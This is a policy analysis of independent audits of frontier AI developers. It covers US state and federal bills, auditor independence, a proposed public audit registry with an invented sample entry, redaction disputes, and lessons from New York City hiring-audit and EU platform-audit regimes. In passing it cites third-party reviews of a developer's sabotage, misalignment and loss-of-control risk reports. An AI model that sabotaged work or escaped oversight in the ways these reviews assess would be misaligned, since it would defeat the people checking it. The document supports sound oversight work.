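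Illinois gives auditors a right to "materials," which clearly covers documents, but a company could argue that it doesn't cover interviews or tests of the model. An audit might then be only a review of paperwork. Illinois also tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which exist for accounting but mostly haven't been developed for AI.

Goodman described a circular problem in which nobody trains auditors until a law requires audits. The bill addresses this by making the assessment duty begin only once a licensed IVO exists. But a single IVO would be enough to trigger the duty for every very large developer, and if nobody qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin.

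The federal bill aims to displace state laws including Illinois's SB 315, according to the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, so the first audit in Illinois may never take place.

### Following the plan and having a good plan

Suppose Colossus promises in its safety framework to test each new model on 50 hacking exercises, and to add safeguards if the model solves more than 45. The next model solves 44, and Colossus releases it without extra safeguards. An auditor who checks compliance would confirm that Colossus ran all 50 exercises, counted honestly and followed its rule, and Colossus would pass. An IVO would ask why the limit is 45, whether the exercises resemble real attacks, and what a criminal could do with a model that solves 44.

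The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, draws the same distinction. The IVO judges whether a framework would reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it, and the auditor certifies that the company follows it. Colossus needs both because even an excellent framework doesn't reduce risk unless the company carries it out.

A compliance audit has the weakness Goodman saw in checking only a developer's own claims, because a developer can easily follow a framework that commits it only to "appropriate measures." Illinois requires each framework to cover ten topics, including security and the internal use of models, but sets no minimum standard for how well a company must handle them. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make even its compliance audit more demanding.

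Compliance is still easier to judge than whether 45 is a safe limit, since Colossus either ran the 50 exercises or didn't. The limit's safety depends on uncertain forecasts and on how much danger the public should accept, and that judgment is awkward to leave to a private firm.

Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This test seems too weak. A model with $20 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster has an expected loss of $1 billion. On the simplest reading, it passes easily, even if a $10 million safeguard would halve the risk. A better test would also require any safeguard that costs far less than the harm it is likely to prevent. The Under Secretary could perhaps add this when setting minimum requirements for assessments.

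The bill's procedure is stricter than its test. An IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and Colossus at the same time, which leaves the company less room to bargain over the findings. Colossus would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether the fixes are adequate. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it. It would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could stop a release, which the IVO could not do itself.

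### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Under both the Illinois law and the federal bill, the company chooses its own auditor and pays for the audit. Both prohibit a compliance auditor and its client from holding a financial interest in each other, and neither allows the fee to depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious forms of bribery, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients.

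This problem is worse in frontier AI because there are so few clients. In other fields, a common rule of thumb is that no client should supply more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15%. The United States may barely have seven very large developers, and rival auditors would want some of them as clients. Brundage and colleagues concede that the limit might have to be higher for AI, or that auditors might need other kinds of work too.

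The FRONTIER Act has a version of the same difficulty. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, but the industry would then pay for its assessments. The bill leaves most of the details to regulations on conflicts of interest and sources of funding. It would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on whether IVOs are really independent.

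It would be better if developers did not choose the auditors they pay. A public body could collect a fee from every large developer, assign the auditors and pay them from the pool. Illinois already has part of such a system, since its emergency management agency can divide the cost of running the law among the large developers. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay auditors at AAL-3, and they hoped for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

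The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. Under AEF-1, evaluators' pay may not depend on their results, and they must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. They should be free to choose their own methods, and should identify themselves and explain the scope of their evaluation, the limits on their access and any restrictions on what they may publish. This would improve on contracts that often stay secret. But AEF-1 can't make a developer agree to good terms, and a conflict of interest remains even after an evaluator discloses it.

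Personal interests are also hard to avoid because many experts on frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They also favour a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. If a long wait would rule out too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor without such ties.

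### Licences for private auditors

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made the general case for licensed private oversight of AI. They argued that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation doesn't make companies answer to the public. They proposed that governments decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods.

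The FRONTIER Act follows much the same plan. An applicant for an IVO licence would submit its proposed tests, its method for keeping them up to date and its staff's qualifications. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for leaving the choice of tests to competing organisations and holding them responsible for real-world results.

IVOs could compete to be lenient, because the companies choose among them. The bill's main defence against this is the threat of losing the licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored. An IVO would also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

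This works best for failures that happen often enough to notice. If a restaurant inspector misses dirty kitchens, customers will soon get sick, but AI catastrophes should be rare even if the auditing is poor. A careless IVO could approve risky models for years before one caused a disaster. The government would therefore have to judge IVOs mainly by smaller incidents and by checking their work. The bill helps by letting the Under Secretary order a new assessment to check an earlier finding.

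Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its own willful misconduct. Victims would have to prove this with clear and convincing evidence, and could not win against an IVO that had followed the rules. Some legal protection may be justified, because an auditor with a few dozen staff could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse to examine the most dangerous models without protection. Brundage and colleagues also favour limited protection, if auditors follow best practice and somebody remains liable. The bill meets the second condition because its immunity does not cover the developer, but it is weaker on the first because a careless IVO would be immune too.

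### Too few and too close

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out people at METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had just moved to METR. They also object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about catastrophes from AI.

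METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to judge their models.

The reply about funding is the strongest, because METR's funding arrangement removes its most direct reason to please a client. But METR still depends on developers for access, and a developer that disliked its findings could choose not to invite it back. Legally requiring developers to give auditors access would help more than any promise by METR.

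The two complaints also suggest opposite biases, since friends at a company might make an auditor too lenient, while a belief that AI could cause a catastrophe might make the same auditor too harsh. These biases won't reliably cancel out, because an auditor could be easy on a friend's company and hard on its rival. Bringing in auditors from other backgrounds is a reasonable response. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defence contractor that already evaluates AI systems for clients, and Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Booz Allen is further from the movement, but it has its own clients to please. Musk's plan would give competitors access to each other's secrets.

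The shortage of auditors should be easier to fix than the closeness, though it will take time. Brundage and colleagues propose basic credentials for auditors and further ones for specialties such as biosecurity. They also propose training academics who already have many of the technical skills. Large accounting or security firms could work with small groups of AI specialists, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole report. The FRONTIER Act allows IVOs to subcontract in this way and holds subcontractors to the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest.

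More auditors would also make it practical to have a second team repeat part of an audit with the same access. If METR and Booz Allen independently reached the same conclusion about Colossus, it would matter much less whether any of the people involved were married to each other.

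## What a registry entry would show and what would be withheld

Under the FRONTIER Act, Colossus and Commons would each post an audit report on its own website. A hospital choosing between their models would have to find both reports and work out whether the auditors had checked the same things. An audit registry would put both reports in one official, searchable place. NTIA proposed such a registry but left its design open.

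### What a registry is for

A registry would have every auditor fill in the same fields, because reports are hard to compare when each auditor chooses its own headings. Companies may not welcome such comparisons. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on a pilot assessment of several AI companies, METR acknowledged that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them and that its work depends on good relations with them. A public office with a legal right to the reports would need the companies' goodwill less. Comparison can also mislead, so each entry should give the audit's assurance level next to its findings.

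A registry can also reveal that an audit is missing. If Colossus publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped its audit or disliked the result. The registry therefore needs a list of every company that must be audited and when each audit is due, along with a record of audits that companies start and abandon. Suppose Colossus hires an auditor in January, learns in March that the findings will be bad, and hires someone else. Without that record, readers would see only the second report. METR's pilot offered companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them leave without public notice. A registry could prevent silent exits by having auditors file a notice when they begin. For much the same reason, medical researchers register clinical trials before enrolling patients.

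Many people besides buyers could use the entries. An insurer could charge a hospital more if the audit of its triage model had expired. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, could compare Colossus's advertisements with its auditor's findings. Regulators could look for patterns across reports, such as one auditor never finding a serious problem in the 40 models it has examined.

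A patient suing Colossus could use a registry entry as proof that the company knew about a fault on a certain date. That would help the patient, but it also gives Colossus a reason to prefer vague audits and to steer auditors away from its worst problems. Standard fields and a legal right of access for auditors would make this harder, though probably not impossible.

### Filing, checking, correcting and withdrawing an entry

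The next filing after the opening notice would be the full report. The auditor should send it to the registry and the company on the same day, much as an IVO would have to send its assessments to the government and the developer together. In the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit, the auditor instead gives the report to the company, which has 30 days to publish it. A registry could let the company use those 30 days to propose redactions and give a reason for each.

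The registry's staff could not repeat every audit, but they could confirm that the auditor signed the report, that no field is blank, that every redaction has a reason, and that the public summary matches the full text. Checking the summary matters because the bill lets the company write the "high-level summary" of the findings. Colossus could truthfully sum up a worrying report as "substantial compliance". Having the auditor write the summary would be safer.

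When a registry corrects an entry, it should keep the original version public. METR (2026) did this in May with its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, the company's own account of the dangers of its models. METR published both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so a buyer who had relied on the original could see what had changed. It also promised a further update if Anthropic changed its report in ways that affected METR's opinion.

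Withdrawn entries should stay in the registry, with the date and the reason, or a company could erase a bad record. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that no longer believes its favourable finding must tell the Under Secretary for AI Security and the developer, but nobody has to tell the public. The next full assessment might be six months away, and the developer would have another 30 days to publish it. Colossus could therefore display a favourable report for about seven months after the IVO disowned it.

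### A sample entry

In the illustrative entry below, Colossus, its model, its auditor (Harrow Assurance) and all the results are invented. The entry describes a yearly compliance audit at AAL-2, the moderate level. The last column compares each field with what the FRONTIER Act would require in the published report of such an audit.

| Field | Sample entry | Would the FRONTIER Act require it? |
|---|---|---|
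| Model and version | Colossus 7, version 7.2, on sale since March 3, 2029. Harrow did not examine the version that Colossus's engineers use. | Not expressly. The audit is of the company's compliance, and the report need not list models. |
| Auditor | Harrow Assurance. One of its nine team members left Colossus 14 months ago. | Yes: the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature |
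| Payer | Colossus paid $1.4 million, which was 9% of Harrow's income for the year. | No |
| Criteria | Colossus's safety framework of January 2029, including its rule to add safeguards if a model solves more than 45 of 50 hacking exercises | Mostly. The framework is the standard, and the report must explain the auditor's method. |
| Access given | Four months; prompts, test logs, release records and 22 interviews. Colossus refused access to the weights. | Partly. The report must describe the information reviewed, but only an IVO has to list limits on its access. |
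| Findings | Colossus substantially followed its framework. It ran all 50 exercises, and the model solved 44. It released version 7.1 two days before its head of safety approved it. | Yes: whether the company substantially complied, and any material deviation with the reason for it |
| Unresolved problems | Engineers can still release an update without the head of safety's approval. Colossus has promised a fix by September 30. | Partly. The report must include any recommendations, but not whether the company acts on them. |
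| Redactions | The text of the exercises (security) and the number of chips used in training (trade secret). Harrow saw both and says that neither affects its conclusion. | Partly. The company must describe and justify each redaction, but the auditor need not say whether it matters. |
| Expiry | May 31, 2030, or when Colossus lets the model control customers' computers, if that comes first | No, although a new audit is due each year |

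The hospital would first notice that the model and version were missing. Without them, it could not tell whether Harrow had examined the product it was about to buy. An expiry date matters almost as much. Existing law handles expiry better, but only for hiring software. New York City employers may not use a hiring program if its last bias audit is more than a year old, and they must publish a summary of the audit's results and the date they began using the program.

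The payer field should include non-monetary support as well as money. METR takes no payment from developers, but they have given it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An entry that only said "unpaid" would leave out this access, which METR needs from the companies. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. If the registry included both arrangements, readers could compare them for themselves.

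Findings and unresolved problems need a common scale, or different auditors will use "significant" to mean different things. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has a usable one. The review covers Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage. METR gave Anthropic's main claims separate ratings for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and METR's own agreement. It called a problem "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, "significant" if it added real uncertainty but did not overturn that conclusion, and "critical" if it was likely to change it. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but found significant problems in the reasoning, a distinction that a simple pass or fail would not have shown.

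### How close the two bills come

The FRONTIER Act would produce most of the material for a registry of audits but would not create one. Large developers would publish their compliance audits on their own sites, and very large developers would also publish their IVO assessments. The Under Secretary would receive copies but would not have to compile them for the public. Companies must store the unredacted compliance audit for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but the bill doesn't require them to keep old reports online, so they could take down the public copy when the next one is ready.

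The audit reports would also lack a common format. The bill requires a machine-readable format for the reports that accompany new models, but not for audits. The Under Secretary could require one by regulation, since the bill lets the office set the format of every publication. The public could not fill gaps by requesting the government's copies of IVO assessments, because the bill exempts them from the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles people to request federal records.

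The bill creates one official list, a registry of developers. Each large frontier developer would have to file a yearly statement giving its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the Under Secretary would publish a list of the developers that had filed. Colossus would be on the list whether its last audit was good, bad or a year late. Midway and Lockpick would not be, since neither counts as a large frontier developer.

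The list is still a good start, because it names most of the companies that must have an audit. Congress could turn it into a basic registry by adding columns for the auditor's name, the date of the last report, the date the next is due, and a link to the report. That would cost very little, and a late audit would appear as a blank entry.

The Secure AI Act, Mark Warner's Senate bill, would have NIST keep a public registry of frontier models, and providers would have to register a model before introducing it into commerce, according to King & Spalding. An entry would describe the model rather than an audit of it. The bill also provides for government testing, but the NSA's director would use the results to give the developer guidance, which the developer could ignore. A hospital could learn from the registry that a model exists, but not whether anyone independent had examined it or what they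 found. The registry would probably also omit Colossus's internal models.

The Senate registry's one advantage over the House list would be that it could include Lockpick's model. Sen. Mark Warner's package also includes an FTC registry of trusted AI agents, according to his office (2026), but that too would be a list of products.

### Who decides what is "disclosable"

NTIA's word "disclosable" could cover only the audits a company is willing to publish, or every audit minus the passages a rule allows the company to withhold. If companies decide what to publish, Colossus could stay out of the registry by calling its whole audit confidential.

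In 2026, AI companies and their evaluators argued over what the evaluators could publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. The two sides had discussed letting employees watch the evaluators work, and stopping evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The first measure would conflict with the advice of Brundage and colleagues, who say companies should not watch the tests.

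*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to two people, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it already knows choose their own methods, findings and what to publish, while it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms as they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts. Reuters also saw a contract stating that companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without company consent, so looser terms seem possible.

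Anthropic's exception for new firms matters because the FRONTIER Act is meant to attract them. If every developer insisted on approving the reports of inexperienced auditors, developers would control much of what the new IVOs published, and new firms also have the most to lose by arguing with a client.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access much like an employee's and publish its results. Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

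Anthropic has used that kind of authority unevenly. It had redacted only five passages of the sabotage report that METR reviewed in March, and METR thought publishing them would not have told the public much more about the risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a short review in October, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted none of it.

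METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

METR disagreed publicly with Anthropic even though Anthropic controlled the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but added that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Amodei's promise about key findings therefore seems to have held in this case, although readers could not check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

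Whether that is good enough depends on how settled the field is. Investors can rely on an accountant's short opinion because accountants largely agree on how to reach one. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the study of how AI might escape human control has no settled methods for measuring the risk, and that companies don't make standard claims an auditor could prove or disprove. Cotra thinks researchers can't develop standards if they have to rely on judgments whose basis they can't see. METR's November assessment supports this point. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Anthropic would reply that it can't publish the evidence for other experts without also showing it to competitors and criminals.

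### Three grounds for withholding

*Trade secrets* cause the most trouble. A competitor could use details of Colossus's training methods or computing power, but an auditor may need the same details to explain how fast the model is likely to improve. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. A time limit would settle some of the arguments. The number of chips Colossus used in 2029 might be valuable that year but nearly worthless by 2032, so the registry could automatically restore redacted passages after two or three years unless the company showed they were still sensitive.

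Security is the best reason to withhold details. If Harrow found a way around the safeguards, publishing the method would help attackers. But security is a poor reason to withhold results, and the public entry could still disclose that the safeguards failed, how serious the failure was, and whether Colossus had fixed it. Test questions should also stay secret while auditors are using them.

The FRONTIER Act goes well beyond this by letting companies redact material to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which are the main subject of a safety audit. On a broad reading, Colossus could black out almost every criticism of its safeguards. The bill limits redactions in IVO assessments to what is "reasonably necessary". Its clause on compliance audits has no such limit, although the bill elsewhere calls for "appropriate" redactions and lets the Under Secretary set standards for justifying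 them.

*Privacy* should be the easiest to handle, because an auditor can usually remove names without changing a finding. Users' conversations with a chatbot need more care, since people mention their illnesses and employers. So do interviews with staff. If Colossus has only one head of safety, "a senior safety official told us that managers ignored her" identifies her without naming her. The auditor could report that managers had overruled safety staff and leave out who said so. Privacy is one of the bill's grounds for redacting an IVO assessment, but not a compliance audit, where a company could withhold personal details only if another law or one of the other grounds allowed it.

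### Remedies for too much redaction

Under tiered access, the public might see the sample entry, an insurer or hospital might read more of the report after signing a confidentiality agreement, and the regulator would see all of it. METR already sorts information for its own staff into six levels, from public to known only by the researchers directly involved (METR, 2026). A registry would need fewer levels. A large hospital chain could afford lawyers to negotiate access to the middle level, but a patient could not, so anything a patient needs to know, such as an unfixed fault, should be in the public part.

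A regulator who sees the full text can catch a company that withholds embarrassing information by calling it a trade secret. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that redacts a compliance audit must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Confusingly, another clause entitles the Under Secretary and the Attorney General to see only the redacted version on request. The rules for IVO assessments are clearer. Both officials can demand the full report and its supporting materials, and either of them, or a participating state attorney general, can challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide. A developer that publishes an over-redacted assessment could face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

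That procedure does not extend to compliance audits, and it gives no role to the auditor, who is best placed to object because, unlike readers, the auditor knows what was redacted. Auditors should be able to ask for a ruling, though many would hesitate to challenge a client. METR admitted that in its pilot it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. The Under Secretary should therefore also check a random sample of redactions without waiting for a complaint.

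The registry could also forbid companies to redact conclusions. The ban would have to cover the auditor's overall opinion, the rating for each kind of risk, any serious unresolved problem, and the limits on the auditor's access. Neither of the FRONTIER Act's redaction clauses protects these. A few conclusions would be hard cases, such as "the model can shut down a regional power grid," which might attract malicious readers. The auditor could state it more generally, as a critical risk of cyberattack, and give the regulator the details.

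Protecting conclusions would not be enough if most of the evidence behind them were hidden. METR has a useful way to warn readers of this. In reviewing the sabotage report, it asked how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company's interests outweighed the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. It also corrected the stated reasons for two redactions. One passage withheld as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and another withheld for public safety also concerned the company's operational security. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

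Every registry entry could include a short version of that table. In the sample entry, Harrow says that neither redaction affects its conclusion, so the hospital can mostly ignore them. The entry for METR's November assessment would instead show that most of the strongest evidence is missing from the public version, so an insurer might reasonably ask to see more before relying on it.

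## What happened where audits and registrations had to be made public

Harrow's sample entry assumes that Colossus files one. Several laws already require companies to publish audits or register what they do, and researchers have counted how many companies comply. The closest precedent for an AI audit registry is a New York City law on hiring software.

### Hiring software in New York City

Local Law 144 covers programs that score, rank or sort applicants for jobs or promotions. Besides the yearly bias audit and public summary, employers must notify applicants, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

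The audit consists mostly of one calculation. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the program advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 makes employers publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

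For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to look for these audits as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The true share may be lower, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers whose audits they had already found.

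Nobody outside the companies can know whether those 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the program's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one would need an audit, if the other's recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to tell anyone, and there is no formal procedure for challenging its decision.

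A missing audit could mean that the employer uses no such program, has never heard of the law, believes it is exempt, or is still looking for an auditor. It could also mean that the employer paid for an audit and hid the result, or posted it somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied but couldn't tell how many others broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its program wasn't covered.

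The published audits also reported suspiciously good results. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many, perhaps most, of the programs on the market would fall below that line. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered program and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios in two categories before the students began searching.

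An employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it, because anyone who wants to sue could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence. Wright and colleagues point out that a federal discrimination case can cost far more than the city's maximum fine, which they put at $547,500 a year. But the first federal settlement over a biased hiring algorithm, with the tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2023, was for only $365,000. The size of the fine probably matters less than the chance of having to pay it. Two years after the law took effect, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Auditing the Audits* that they knew of no enforcement action.

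### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because there was no central registry to search. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several programs or types of job. Some employers and auditors had erased old reports by posting new ones at the same web address. Another report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, and outsiders again couldn't tell whether the other employers had broken the law or stopped using the software.

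In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with the nine ratios out of 386, because it is a share of audits rather than of individual ratios. Each audit contains many ratios, for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two, and one low ratio is enough to include the audit in the 53%.

Missing data made even the good ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and auditors leave these people out of the calculation. Suppose the program in the example above also rejected 30 applicants who had not stated their sex. If all 30 were women, the program advanced 40 of 130 women rather than 40 of 100, and the impact ratio drops from 0.8 to about 0.62. When Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case assumption for each group in turn, 70% of the ratios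 could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

Some audits had little to do with the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from many employers that use the same program, so a company can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. The law also allows invented test data when there isn't enough real data, and at least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Another auditor announced whether each program had "passed", and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a program.

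Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a program, and want the agency to publish all audits in one place and keep the old ones. Their model is the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, where the US government collects audits of organisations that spend federal grants. A registry like this would have saved them most of the searching. But it wouldn't have made results from a random number generator more informative about bias, so an AI audit registry would also need rules on what data an auditor may use.

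### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had mostly waited for complaints. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department.

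A better hotline would not have helped much, because most applicants cannot tell that a program rejected them, let alone that the program needed an audit. The law requires employers to notify them, but an employer that ignores the audit requirement will probably ignore the notice requirement too.

The comptroller's other main finding, that city staff missed potential violations in published audits, is more worrying for a registry. City staff had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The audits were public, so finding these problems required no special access to a company or its software. According to DLA Piper, city staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Under Secretary for AI Security could just as easily confirm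 that an audit of Colossus had arrived without learning anything from it.

The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their software where appropriate. The department also has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients in November to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. A few large fines under Local Law 144 would quickly change the advice lawyers give employers about posting a bad audit.

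### Yearly audits of the largest online platforms

A missing audit is much easier to spot under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). The law requires a yearly independent audit of every online platform or search engine that the EU has designated as "very large", meaning it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The list of designated services is public, so anyone can check it against the published reports. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) could therefore name the two listed services that had not published an audit by December 2025, Temu and XNXX.com.

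The auditor checks the service against dozens of separate obligations, from labelling advertisements to assessing the risks that the service creates for society. The opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and unless it is positive, the auditor must recommend fixes and a timetable, under the article of the DSA quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. KPMG, which is itself a DSA auditor, counted the results of the first two rounds:

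| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Any other overall opinion, or none | 3 | 4 |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Platforms did badly in the overall opinions but fairly well on individual obligations. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* likewise reported that companies complied with more than 85% of the requirements on average in the first round. Auditors generally gave a negative overall opinion even when a platform had failed only a few of its obligations. When 19 of 23 services get the same grade, readers can learn almost nothing from it about which are worse. A registry of AI audits would have the same problem if each entry had only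 one overall grade, which is another reason to rate each kind of risk separately.

Auditors also handled similar cases differently. The European Commission was investigating X, Facebook and Instagram during the 2025 audits. X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any single obligation but gave a negative overall opinion because of the investigations. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. In KPMG's count, Wikipedia went from being the only service without a negative opinion in 2024 to having the highest share of them in 2025. Part of that change may come from KPMG's method. Wikipedia's auditor graded whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each grade to every obligation in the article, so one bad grade could count several times.

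A common form for auditors would not solve all of this, because the platforms themselves use different formats and measures in the data they publish. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) found this in a study of 19 audit reports from the first rounds. If Colossus counts every attempt to misuse its model and Commons counts only the successful ones, their figures will not be comparable, even if excellent audits confirm both.

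### Cautious auditors

Three large accounting firms did most of the early DSA audits. EY audited five of the eight social media platforms in the first round, and KPMG and Deloitte audited one each, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The firms' reports ran to many hundreds of pages, which the review found mostly repetitive. KPMG noted that some reports did not explain how the auditor had tested each obligation, so readers often couldn't tell whether a check had been thorough.

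For several social media platforms, the auditors reached no conclusion on how well the company had assessed and reduced its risks to society, because the Commission was still investigating. Auditors have good reasons not to contradict a regulator during an investigation. But regulators usually investigate the most serious problems, so people who read the audits learn least about those problems.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the exception. It gave negative opinions even on matters under investigation, while EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish a more cautious norm through an industry coalition, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X then changed auditors, and the new one gave no negative opinions. X may have fixed its problems by then. But of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed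 auditors, and X's change meant that the best-known critic among the auditors lost its client after one year. Other auditors have surely noticed. This is good evidence for having a public body assign auditors, since publishing the reports didn't stop X from replacing a critical one.

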